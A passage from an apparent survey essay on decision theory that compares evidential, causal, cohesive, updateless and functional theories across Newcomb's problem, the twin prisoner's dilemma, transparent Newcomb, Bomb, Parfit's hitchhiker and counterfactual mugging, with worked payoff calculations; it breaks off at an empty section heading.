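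The rule causes trouble for Barnett's own statement of the problem, which follows a version that James Joyce quotes. In it, the predictor is a psychologist who may have studied the agent's childhood or may know of a gene that predetermines the choice. The gene exists before the neurons do, so if the psychologist relied on it, the prediction is not an effect of the policy, and the case for one-boxing disappears. Barnett concedes in a footnote on a related case that the line between an influence on a policy and a part of it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

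Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) argues by a similar route that causal theorists should take one box. In his "reflexive" models, the common cause of the act and the prediction is the agent's decision situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions. Barnett explains that the agent can then simplify the graph by deleting the common cause and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow only stands in for the deleted cause, and Spohn denies that there is any backward causation, though the arrow looks like it. Barnett suspects that the two theories are equivalent. If so, putting Spohn's kind of dependence into Meacham's formula gives one-boxing when the agent already existed at the time of the prediction, but doesn't help when the agent did not yet exist.

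Barnett also compares the theory with the graphical version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein proposed in 2015. The formulas look identical, but arrows in the UDT graph can stand for logical as well as causal relations.

Soares and Fallenstein used a blackmail case to argue that the logical arrows are necessary. A researcher has a copy of an AI's source code and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 unless the AI pays her $100 to disable it. She will release it only if she is confident that the AI would pay. After she gets the code, but before she decides, the AI can modify itself so that it never pays. Soares and Fallenstein held that even a causal agent choosing a policy would see no benefit in this, because its modification can't influence the copy she is studying. Barnett replies that the policy is the original source code, which caused both the copy and the modification.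 An agent that chooses at that level modifies itself, and the researcher, who can work this out, doesn't release the virus.

The theories do disagree about a twin version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that follow the same decision procedure each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Barnett imagines a professor who writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard, which two students then program into two machines. The writing is a common cause of both machines' behaviour, so each machine should cooperate. Now suppose the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently arrive at the same algorithm. Neither design caused the other, so under Barnett's theory each machine should defect.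 Under UDT, each machine should cooperate in both cases, because the machines run the same computation regardless of how they came to be designed.

### Updatelessness and causation as separate choices

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ways in which UDT differs from ordinary causal theory. A mechanised graph gives every variable a second node for the rule that governs it. The agent's policy is the rule that governs its decision, and the rule that governs the prediction depends on that policy.

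Two choices together give six decision theories. The first is whether to evaluate a decision given what the agent has observed (updateful) or a policy without conditioning on observations (updateless). The second is how the option bears on the rest of the graph. Evidential theories condition on the option, causal theories intervene on it in a graph of physical causes, and functional theories intervene on it in a graph that also has logical links.

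| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | Cooperate |

In updateless causal theory, choosing a policy is enough to make an agent take one box, but not to make it cooperate with its twin. MacDermott and colleagues explain that there are two ways to imagine changing the policy of an agent whose twin has identical source code. A causal theorist imagines changing the result of compiling the code in this agent alone, which leaves the twin as it was. Only a functional theorist imagines changing the result wherever the code is compiled, which changes the twin as well.

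The one-boxing verdict for updateless causal theory still depends on the graph. MacDermott and colleagues include an arrow from the agent's policy to the predictor's rule. In Meacham's case, the prediction comes before the agent's birth, so a causal theorist would have to leave that arrow out, and the entry would change to "both boxes".

They also ask how an agent could learn what it needs to know. An evidential agent can watch similar agents and record how they fare. A causal agent needs an experiment that randomly assigns acts, or policies if the agent is updateless. Nobody can yet describe a suitable experiment for a functional agent, because that would require making a piece of code compile differently everywhere, and no one knows how to do that. They conclude that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory.

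### A predictor that reads a gene

That conclusion depends on how often evidential and logical dependence differ. They differ, for example, if the predictor ignores the agent's reasoning and fills the box for anyone with a gene that 99% of one-boxers carry and 99% of two-boxers lack.

An evidential cohesive agent that expects the correlation to hold for its own strategy takes one box, because one-boxing has the usual expected payoff of $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. But the gene contains no computation that matches the agent's. If only logical and causal links count, the agent is equally likely to carry the gene under either policy, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

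Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction with the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people love smoking and gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and everyone else 1% of the time. These numbers match those in Newcomb's problem, and philosophers have often concluded that a consistent agent must either take one box and not smoke or take both boxes and smoke.

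Yudkowsky and Soares think one should take one box and smoke. They imagine offering a causal theorist two binding commitments. She would accept a commitment to one-boxing before the predictor acts, because it would make the million more likely, but she would refuse a commitment never to smoke, because it would not improve her health. This shows that the cases differ, but the reasoning is causal, and Barnett's theory distinguishes the cases equally well without any logical links.

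An evidential cohesive agent may not have to refrain from smoking either. A comprehensive strategy takes the agent's utilities as an input, so a lesion that works only by giving people a taste for smoking changes the decision problem they face, not the strategy they follow. Following the strategy "smoke if you enjoy it" is then no evidence of the lesion, and the agent should smoke. The agent would have reason to refrain only if the lesion changed what people do when their beliefs and desires are the same. The gene in the predictor's test must have this unusual effect too.

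Another standard objection to evidential theory does not apply to the cohesive version. In XOR Blackmail, an infallible and honest predictor finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. It sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. An ordinary evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites. Barnett cites the case as one reason to read the colon in Meacham's formula causally.

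But a cohesive agent judges its strategy before any letter comes. Suppose it begins with a 10% credence in termites. Its strategy is no evidence about termites, because it only determines whether the letter arrives at houses with termites or at houses without them. A strategy of paying therefore costs 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,900 on average, while a strategy of refusing costs 100,000, so the evidential cohesive agent refuses.

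For a prediction that varies in when and how the predictor made it, the verdicts come out as follows.

| Theory | Works out the choice from a scan yesterday | Works out the choice before the agent's birth | Reads a correlated gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential cohesive | One box | One box | One box |
| Causal cohesive, strategy as disposition | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal cohesive, strategy as sum of acts | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
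| UDT with logical counterfactuals | One box | One box | Both boxes |

### Two forms of UDT

The last row specifies logical counterfactuals because UDT comes in two forms. In one, which functional decision theory uses, the agent intervenes on its algorithm's output and asks what would be different if the algorithm returned something else. In the other, the agent conditions on the statement that its algorithm returns a certain output, which requires credences about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out.

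Dai leans towards conditioning because he finds it simpler and more elegant, and he knows of no compelling argument for using causal graphs to reason about logic. Soares has given this disagreement as one reason why functional decision theory has a different name. MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless class Dai's theory with the functional ones. They note that Dai intends it to be evidential, but it seems to give a different answer from updateless evidential theory in the smoking lesion problem. It is also unclear whether a conditioning UDT agent takes one box when the predictor reads a gene. That depends on whether the agent's mathematical intuition treats the output of its code as evidence about the gene, and Dai leaves the intuition unspecified.

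Kollin argues for conditioning in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a forum post about twins that are similar but not identical. A real agent could not carry out UDT perfectly. It would estimate some quantities by sampling and use rules of thumb for others. A second agent with a different amount of computing power would take different shortcuts, so strictly speaking the two would be running different algorithms. If one agent intervenes on the output of its own algorithm, the other's output stays the same, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever the other does.

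Conditioning does not require the algorithms to be identical. Both agents are trying to do what ideal UDT would recommend, so one agent's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. With the payoffs above, a conditioning agent should cooperate if it is more than 50.05% confident that the other will choose as it does, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

Kollin considers whether a counterfactual agent might cooperate on the chance that the algorithms are exactly the same. He thinks this chance is too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference would break the link. But the chance needed to justify cooperation depends on the payoffs. Here, cooperation gains $999,000 if the algorithms match and loses $1,000 if they don't, so a credence above one in a thousand is enough. His argument is stronger in dilemmas where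 the possible gain and loss are closer in size, because the agent would need to be much more confident of a match.

Kollin also considers agents that follow UDT perfectly in easy cases and approximate it only in hard ones. If both agents treat the prisoner's dilemma as an easy case, they might share an algorithm for it. He argues that they would have to divide easy cases from hard ones in exactly the same place. This seems too strict. A reader objected below the post that people add logical nodes to a causal model because the nodes are useful, and that different agents can reasonably draw them differently. On that view, two programs that differ only in some remote case could share a node for the case at hand. This makes cooperation easier to justify, but it requires a standard for how much similarity is enough, and conditioning handles degrees of similarity well.

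Levinstein and Soares need such an account in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). According to Kollin, they have the agent reason that its twin will match it because the twin runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm, but they don't explain why an approximation should be enough.

The same difficulty can arise in Newcomb's problem. A counterfactual UDT agent takes one box if the predictor simulates it exactly, but it might take both if the predictor is only a very good psychologist, because the predictor's model of the agent is then a different algorithm. Kollin sees a good argument for one-boxing if the predictor is approximating this particular agent's algorithm, flaws included, since its model is then derived from that algorithm. He doesn't pursue the question and claims only that conditioning is the better choice for someone who wants an updateless agent to cooperate reliably with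 agents like itself. He accepts that agents with very little computing power might fail to cooperate either way.

### Supposing that one's own algorithm returns something else

A more basic objection to logical counterfactuals is that they require us to suppose something mathematically impossible. If an algorithm returns "one box" on a certain input, it cannot return "both" on that input. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that anyone knows how to suppose that it does. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his criticisms on his blog after the journal rejected the paper.

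In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. From the false supposition that the algorithm returns "both", one can derive that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. Barnett similarly points out that one can use the same falsehood to "prove" that the worse of two acts has as high a utility as one likes.

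Schwarz adds that an agent making this supposition would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. In that case, the agent's credences would violate the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else the agent should hold fixed while it varies the algorithm's output in Newcomb's problem. If it doesn't hold fixed the algorithm's output in an unrelated problem, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in that other problem.

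Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm returned something else, and people seem able to think about being predicted. These examples show that useful reasoning of this kind exists, but they don't supply the rules for it. Mathematicians can also reason this way about the conjecture because they don't know whether it is true, whereas an agent that has already worked out what it will do doesn't have that uncertainty.

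Schwarz wonders why the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses both boxes here", which is true of some agents and false of others. Barnett proposes nearly the same thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor has examined the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match the imagined act, the agent would have to imagine everyone who predicts the actual function behaving as if it had returned something else, which is the same impossible supposition as before. This objection is good if the agent imagines switching functions at the last moment. But if it imagines having always been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that agent instead, and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything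 impossible.

Causally supposing that an agent is a different kind of agent changes a prediction only if the prediction was made after the agent became the kind it is. It doesn't alter a prediction made before the agent's birth, or the design of a twin that someone else built independently. An agent that wants these to vary with its choice has to condition on its plan or rely on logical counterfactuals.

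Schwarz would not object to a theory that drops the link between an agent's plan and events before the agent's birth. In his example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have lived. According to the theory, he should therefore have children, although he already exists and nothing he does could change that.

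A commenter on the post replied that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned the same way and never made a mistake, because the first ancestor would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he had not meant the match between father and son to be perfect. The case is possible with an imperfect match, and he saw no statistical sense in which followers of functional decision theory do better in it than causal theorists.

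## Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker

In the versions of Newcomb's problem discussed so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did. In two variants, the agent finds out first. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller has already been rescued because of a prediction that she would pay, and she must decide whether to do so. Ordinary evidential theory recommends taking one box when the agent can't see inside, but in these variants it recommends the same choices as causal theory. Theories that evaluate whole plans recommend different choices from both.

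### Two rules for filling the box

A plan for transparent Newcomb covers both what to do on seeing a million in the large box and what to do on seeing it empty. The rule that the predictor fills the large box if it expects one-boxing is therefore incomplete. An agent might take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, and versions of the problem differ on whether the predictor fills the box for such an agent.

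Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version by Gary Drescher, which we'll call the full-box rule. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that the box was full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that plans to take one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty will get $1,000,000 in 99% of cases and $1,000 in the rest. This plan is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average. Always taking one box is worth $10 less, because the agent gives up $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the large box is empty. Always taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

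Meacham discusses an older version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will in fact take one box. This rule is harder to apply, because what the agent does may depend on what it sees, and what it sees depends on the prediction. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw the million, but one if it saw an empty box, would falsify any prediction, so Meacham doesn't let such agents play. For an agent that would take one box if it saw the million, but both if it saw an empty box, either prediction would come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty for this agent.

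| Plan | Full-box rule | Stingy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Always one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $10,010 | Not allowed to play |

In the last column, the stingy predictor puts the wrong contents in the large box one time in a hundred. Only an agent that always takes just the large box is then likely to get the million. One time in a hundred, this agent will find the large box empty, take it anyway, and get nothing, leaving $1,000 behind.

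An evidential cohesive agent gets these figures by conditioning its initial credences on each strategy, provided it is initially uncertain what the box contains. An agent using UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that ranks whole policies, considers what the predictor would have done if the agent's code implemented each policy. If the predictor bases its prediction on that code, the totals are the same, so the two theories agree under either rule. Causal cohesive theory agrees too if the agent's strategy can influence the prediction.

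Dai's original UDT1 can go wrong with the stingy predictor because it chooses one output at a time. When it sees the million, it has to guess what it would do with an empty box. If it guesses that it would take both boxes, then taking one is worth $10,990 and taking both is worth $11,000, so it takes both. Likewise, when it sees an empty box and guesses that it would take both if the box were full, taking both is better. Each guess leads to the choice that the other assumes, and the agent averages $11,000 when a different pair of outputs would have earned $990,000. UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing the pairs directly.

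Ordinary evidential and causal agents update on what they see. Once an agent is certain that the million is there, neither conditioning nor imaging on an act changes that certainty, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If the agent sees that the large box is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $0. Both kinds of agent therefore take both boxes whatever they see, and the predictor usually foresees this.

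An evidential agent would therefore prefer not to see what is in the box. It expects $990,000 when the box is opaque and $11,000 when it is transparent, so it would pay up to $979,000 beforehand for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent can expect to do worse by learning more. A cohesive or updateless agent doesn't need the blindfold, because it does as well when it can see the contents.

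### Who ends up rich

Gibbard and Harper used transparent boxes to turn the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against evidential theorists. In this version, evidential agents end up poor too, and someone who takes one box whatever they see inside can ask them the same question.

Meacham discusses a second example of this kind, from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential bettor bets on the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears, because a win then pays $2 instead of $1 and a loss costs $1 instead of $2. Over the ten games, she expects to lose $7. A causal bettor ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7 overall.

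An evidential cohesive bettor also backs the Yankees, because she compares her strategies before any announcement, when her choice is no evidence about who will win. Her theory thus avoids the loss while keeping evidential supposition.

Under the Binding Principle, a theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. An ordinary evidential agent able to bind itself would commit before looking to taking one box, and before the announcements to betting on the Yankees. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore dismiss both examples, and the argument from riches still favours evidential over causal theory. Meacham rejects the principle, so he thinks the examples succeed. The remaining options are to ignore riches when comparing theories or to be dissatisfied with both standard theories.

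Meacham lists one-boxing with transparent boxes among the counterintuitive consequences of evidential cohesive theory, even though the theory is his own and does well in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the same verdict as a success. They argue that an agent with advance notice would commit to taking one box, and that it shouldn't need a special commitment to do what it could simply do. Some causal theorists are not persuaded, and accept that their theory advises agents to stop following it in future problems of this kind but to keep following it in the present one.

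The difference in attitude may be partly due to the different rules. Under the full-box rule used by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent gives up $1,000 and gets $1,000,000. With Meacham's stingy predictor, the same theories can require an agent to choose an empty box over $1,000, which is much harder to accept.

Schwarz calls one-boxing with transparent boxes insane, though he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also questions whether one-boxers do better. Among people who see a million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. One-boxers do better only if we count the effect of their disposition on what they see. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this effect, but he doesn't think it makes one-boxing rational.

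Greene mentions a principle that counts against treating the two versions differently. Under this principle, people who lack information but can infer which option they would consider best if they had it should choose that option now. An evidential theorist facing an opaque box knows that she would want both boxes whatever she saw inside, yet she takes one. If she accepts the principle, she must make the same choice in both versions, but the principle doesn't determine whether she should take one box or both.

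### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with a far greater sacrifice. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but it costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

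MacAskill uses this case, known as Bomb, against functional decision theory, but we can also derive the verdicts of the two theories discussed here. Suppose the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb. If the agent plans to take Left even when it sees a bomb, it dies only if the predictor makes a mistake. If it considers burning to death as bad as losing $10 billion, this plan costs it 10¹⁰ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴ dollars on average. Planning to take Right on seeing a bomb costs almost exactly $100, because the predictor will almost certainly foresee it and plant the bomb. Taking Left is the better plan unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

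Evidential cohesive theory and UDT1.1 therefore both tell an agent who is looking at the bomb to take it. (Causal cohesive theory recommends Right if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born.)

MacAskill objects that such advice violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking one box in transparent Newcomb already violates this principle. Bomb involves the same conflict, but it shows how bad the outcome can be for an agent who violates the principle.

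Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's piece, replied that we should judge a plan by the probabilities that define the problem. In his view, an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The gambler has already lost his stake, while the agent facing the bomb can still take Right and lose only $100. A defender can answer that a bet you can cancel after losing is a different bet, and that the predictor never offers good odds to people who would cancel. But the agent in Bomb never placed a bet, and critics see no reason why it should honour one that it would have placed.

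Another defence is that one shouldn't judge a theory by a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident. Buying a $100 lottery ticket with that chance of winning a million is foolish, even if the ticket happens to win. However, the buyer doesn't know that the ticket will win, whereas the agent in Bomb can see the bomb.

Critics have also constructed cases in which a terrible act is the normal result of following the theory, so it doesn't depend on a rare mistake and can't be excused as rare. In one of them, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only the people it predicts will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. Being awake is very valuable, so a cohesive or updateless agent would wake up and, thirty years later, cut off its leg.

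In the discussion where Demski replied, another participant pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken that box for free. In that case, the best plan is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb, which costs $100 only when the predictor makes a mistake. Both theories then recommend Right, and the objection disappears. As with the transparent boxes, the best plan depends on which situation the predictor considers.

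The participant thought the objection could still work for people if the simulated agent did see a bomb. A selfish person might reason that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She would therefore conclude that she should take Right. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to histories of the whole world without marking which person in them is "me". Someone else answered that even this person would have bound herself to take Left before opening her eyes. The first participant agreed, but noted that the selfish person had not done so.

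The argument has continued in 2025 and 2026, with some defenders now conceding that taking Left may be irrational but arguing that a sensible person would have committed to it in advance. They recommend committing today to act in all such cases as one would have wanted to be committed to act. This keeps the recommendations but gives up the claim that following them is rational, although Meacham intended his theory to be an account of rational choice.

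Other defenders object to starting the analysis when the agent sees the bomb. They would judge a decision procedure by how well it does on average across the whole problem, including the predictor. An agent that takes Left almost never meets a bomb and almost always saves $100. Critics reply that this is a good test for someone building an agent, but that decision theory is about what it is wise to do in a given situation. Both sides accept the figures, so their disagreement is about which test decision theory should use.

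### Paying the driver

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, but many people are happy with the answer that cohesive and updateless decision theory give to it. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying about her intention to pay. The traveller values her life at $1,000,000 and otherwise cares only about money. Once she is in town, should she pay?

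An ordinary causal agent will not pay, because she has already been rescued and paying would gain her nothing. An ordinary evidential agent will not pay either, because she already knows that she is alive, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee their own decisions, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind.

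Meacham does not discuss this case, so we have to derive the cohesive verdict from his formula. If we count death as 0, a strategy of paying is worth 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010, and a strategy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. An evidential cohesive agent therefore pays. She would still pay if the fee were $989,000, and with a $1,000 fee she would pay any driver who was right more than about 50.03% of the time. A causal cohesive agent also pays if her strategy is a disposition she already has when the driver questions her.

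An updateless agent also pays, even though the driver only reads her face and does not simulate her code. To know whether she can sincerely promise to pay, the traveller has to work out what she will do in town. If she works this out correctly, her expectation in the desert depends on the same reasoning as her later choice, and the driver detects that expectation.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to taking one box under the full-box rule, and we can confirm this from the payoffs. If we add $1,000 to every outcome, the traveller gets $1,000,000 for paying, $1,001,000 for being rescued and refusing, and $1,000 for being left behind. These are the payoffs in transparent Newcomb for an agent that takes both boxes when the large one is empty. The stingy predictor has no counterpart here, because a traveller left in the desert has no further choice to make.

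Some philosophers want to pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions much if they change with the framing. But if so, the popularity of paying the driver is not much evidence for their theory either.

Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of such behaviour another way, by changing what the agent cares about. He applies this to blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma, but it works here as well. If the traveller would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000, paying is rational even under causal decision theory. The driver can see this and rescues her. Most people think the traveller should pay, but this may simply reflect their own honesty and gratitude. To test the theories, we have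 to imagine a traveller who has neither, and paying is then no more intuitive than taking only one box in transparent Newcomb.

### If the traveller's values change

In the hitchhiker case, much can depend on whether an agent ranks strategies by its initial utilities, as in Meacham's first formula, or by its current utilities, as in his second.

Learning what one likes is not a change of this kind. In an exchange with Demski, MacAskill imagined someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. He objected that a theory based on prior expectations would make her choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by her prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. A cohesive agent can follow the same plan, because a strategy takes current credences and utilities as inputs.

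Suppose instead that the traveller's values do change. In the desert, she values her life at $1,000,000, but she knows that in town she will value it at only $500. The driver can foresee this too.

Under the first formula, the traveller still ranks strategies by the utilities she started with, so paying is worth 989,010 and she pays. Under the second, she uses the utilities she has in town. Paying is then worth 0.99 × (500 − 1,000) = −495 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5, so she refuses. The driver foresees this 99 times out of 100 and leaves her to die when she still wants very much to live.

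Only a drastic change makes this difference. If the traveller, once in town, values her life at more than about $1,010, she pays under both formulas. Ordinary causal and evidential agents refuse to pay however much they value their lives.

Meacham would probably not count this loss as an objection to the second formula. He says we shouldn't expect a decision rule to recommend itself to someone who expects her utilities to change, because she will later be choosing with different aims. But the traveller would certainly have bound herself to pay if she could. If cohesive theory is supposed to prescribe what an agent would have bound herself to do, the first formula does this better here.

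Updateless decision theory gives the same answer as the first formula as long as the traveller's code, including its utility function, stays the same. If the journey rewrites the code, the program in town is a different algorithm with a different utility function. It ranks policies by that function and does not pay, which is the second formula's answer.

### If she may not keep to the plan

Cohesive theory evaluates a strategy by supposing that the agent follows it. That can be a poor guide for someone who doubts that she will follow it, such as Meacham's alcoholic, who is deciding whether to go to the bar. Suppose that staying at home is worth 0 to her, going and staying sober 10, and going and drinking −100. She thinks there is an 80% chance that she will drink if she goes.

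Under an ordinary theory, she should take this weakness into account. Going is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78, so she should stay at home. Under cohesive theory, she should go, because the strategy "go and stay sober" is worth 10, more than any other. The theory also requires her not to drink once she is there, but she doesn't expect to comply.

The hitchhiker can run into the same problem. Suppose a second driver offers to take her to town in exchange for her $20,000 watch, which she can hand over on the spot. Accepting is worth $980,000 for certain. Promising the first driver $1,000 and then paying is worth $989,010, so under cohesive theory she should rely on the promise. But if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that she would pay, the first driver's offer is worth the average of $989,010 and $10,000, which is $499,505, and she would do much better to give up the watch.

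A defender might say that if the alcoholic can't resist drinking, staying sober at the bar is not an available act. Strategies include only available acts, so every strategy in which she goes to the bar would also include drinking, and the theory would imply that she should stay home. This reply handles compulsion, but not Meacham's case, in which she can stay sober but probably won't.

Suppose instead that temptation changes what she wants, so that at home she wants to stay sober but at the bar she values a drink above everything else. Under the first formula, an agent who follows the theory perfectly goes to the bar and stays sober, because she still ranks the strategies by her initial utilities. Under the second, she goes because at home she ranks "go and stay sober" highest, but once there she ranks the strategies again by her new utilities and drinks. She has followed the theory throughout,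 yet ends up with the outcome that at home she most wanted to avoid.

Updateless decision theory can represent her doubt. Dai's policies fix what an algorithm returns, and the rest of the world determines what happens next. If the alcoholic's body ignores the output "don't drink" four times out of five, the world program can include this. The policy of going and returning "don't drink" is then worth −78, and UDT1.1 recommends staying home. But this works only if the craving lies outside the algorithm. If it is part of the reasoning that produces the output, supposing that the algorithm returns "don't drink" means supposing that she resists, and UDT1.1 recommends going to the bar as well.

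## Counterfactual mugging

Parfit's hitchhiker pays a driver who has already saved her life. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays someone who has given it nothing and never will. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, presented the case on LessWrong in March 2009, five months before Dai's post. (A commenter later found that an academic named Korff had come up with the same case, and cited a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran.)

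Omega, a predictor known to be reliable and honest, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do without asking. The agent has not heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

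Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. This rules out the argument that, if every quantum possibility occurs somewhere, half of the agent's successors receive the $10,000.

### Before and after the toss

With a perfect predictor, the two plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Tails | Heads | Value before the toss | Value after learning it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
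| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Once the agent conditions on tails, only the loss of 100 remains, so the agent should refuse under both ordinary evidential and causal decision theory. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing is evidence that the box is full, but here the agent is already certain that the coin landed tails, so paying isn't evidence of a better outcome.

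Unlike in the urn example, what the agent would do in one situation determines what it gets in the other, so the best plan can include an act that looks bad once the agent has updated.

An agent that knew about the game in advance would want to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. Even a causal decision theorist would sign this before the toss. She would then pay on tails, since paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. But Nesov's agent learns of the game too late to sign anything, and he asks whether it should pay anyway.

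Before the toss, paying has the higher expected value as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers. At 99% accuracy, for example, the expected value is 0.5 × 9,900 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,900 for paying and 0.5 × 100 = 50 for refusing.

### Dai's program

Counterfactual mugging is the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Dai writes it as a short computer program. Dai has Omega ask for money on heads, but the description here swaps the sides to match Nesov's version. The program takes the result of the toss as its input and starts the agent with $100. On tails, it runs the agent's algorithm S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On heads, it runs a routine that predicts what S would return on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

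The agent aims to maximise its average final balance across the two runs. If S returns "give $100" and the forecast is correct, the balance is $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns a refusal, the balance is $100 on both tails and heads. Giving therefore raises the average by $4,950, as before.

When S receives the input "tails", it must still include the heads run in its comparison, because the prediction routine depends on what S returns on "tails". The input doesn't change the equal weights of the two runs, because those weights are part of the agent's goal.

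The algorithm still has to estimate how good the prediction routine is, which Dai leaves to the algorithm's mathematical intuition. He says paying is best if returning "give $100" makes the matching forecast more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With these prizes, any margin above one percentage point is enough, because it adds more than $50 to the average, while paying subtracts $50.

UDT1 gives the right answer here without having to rank whole policies, because only the input "tails" calls for a choice.

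### The cohesive calculation

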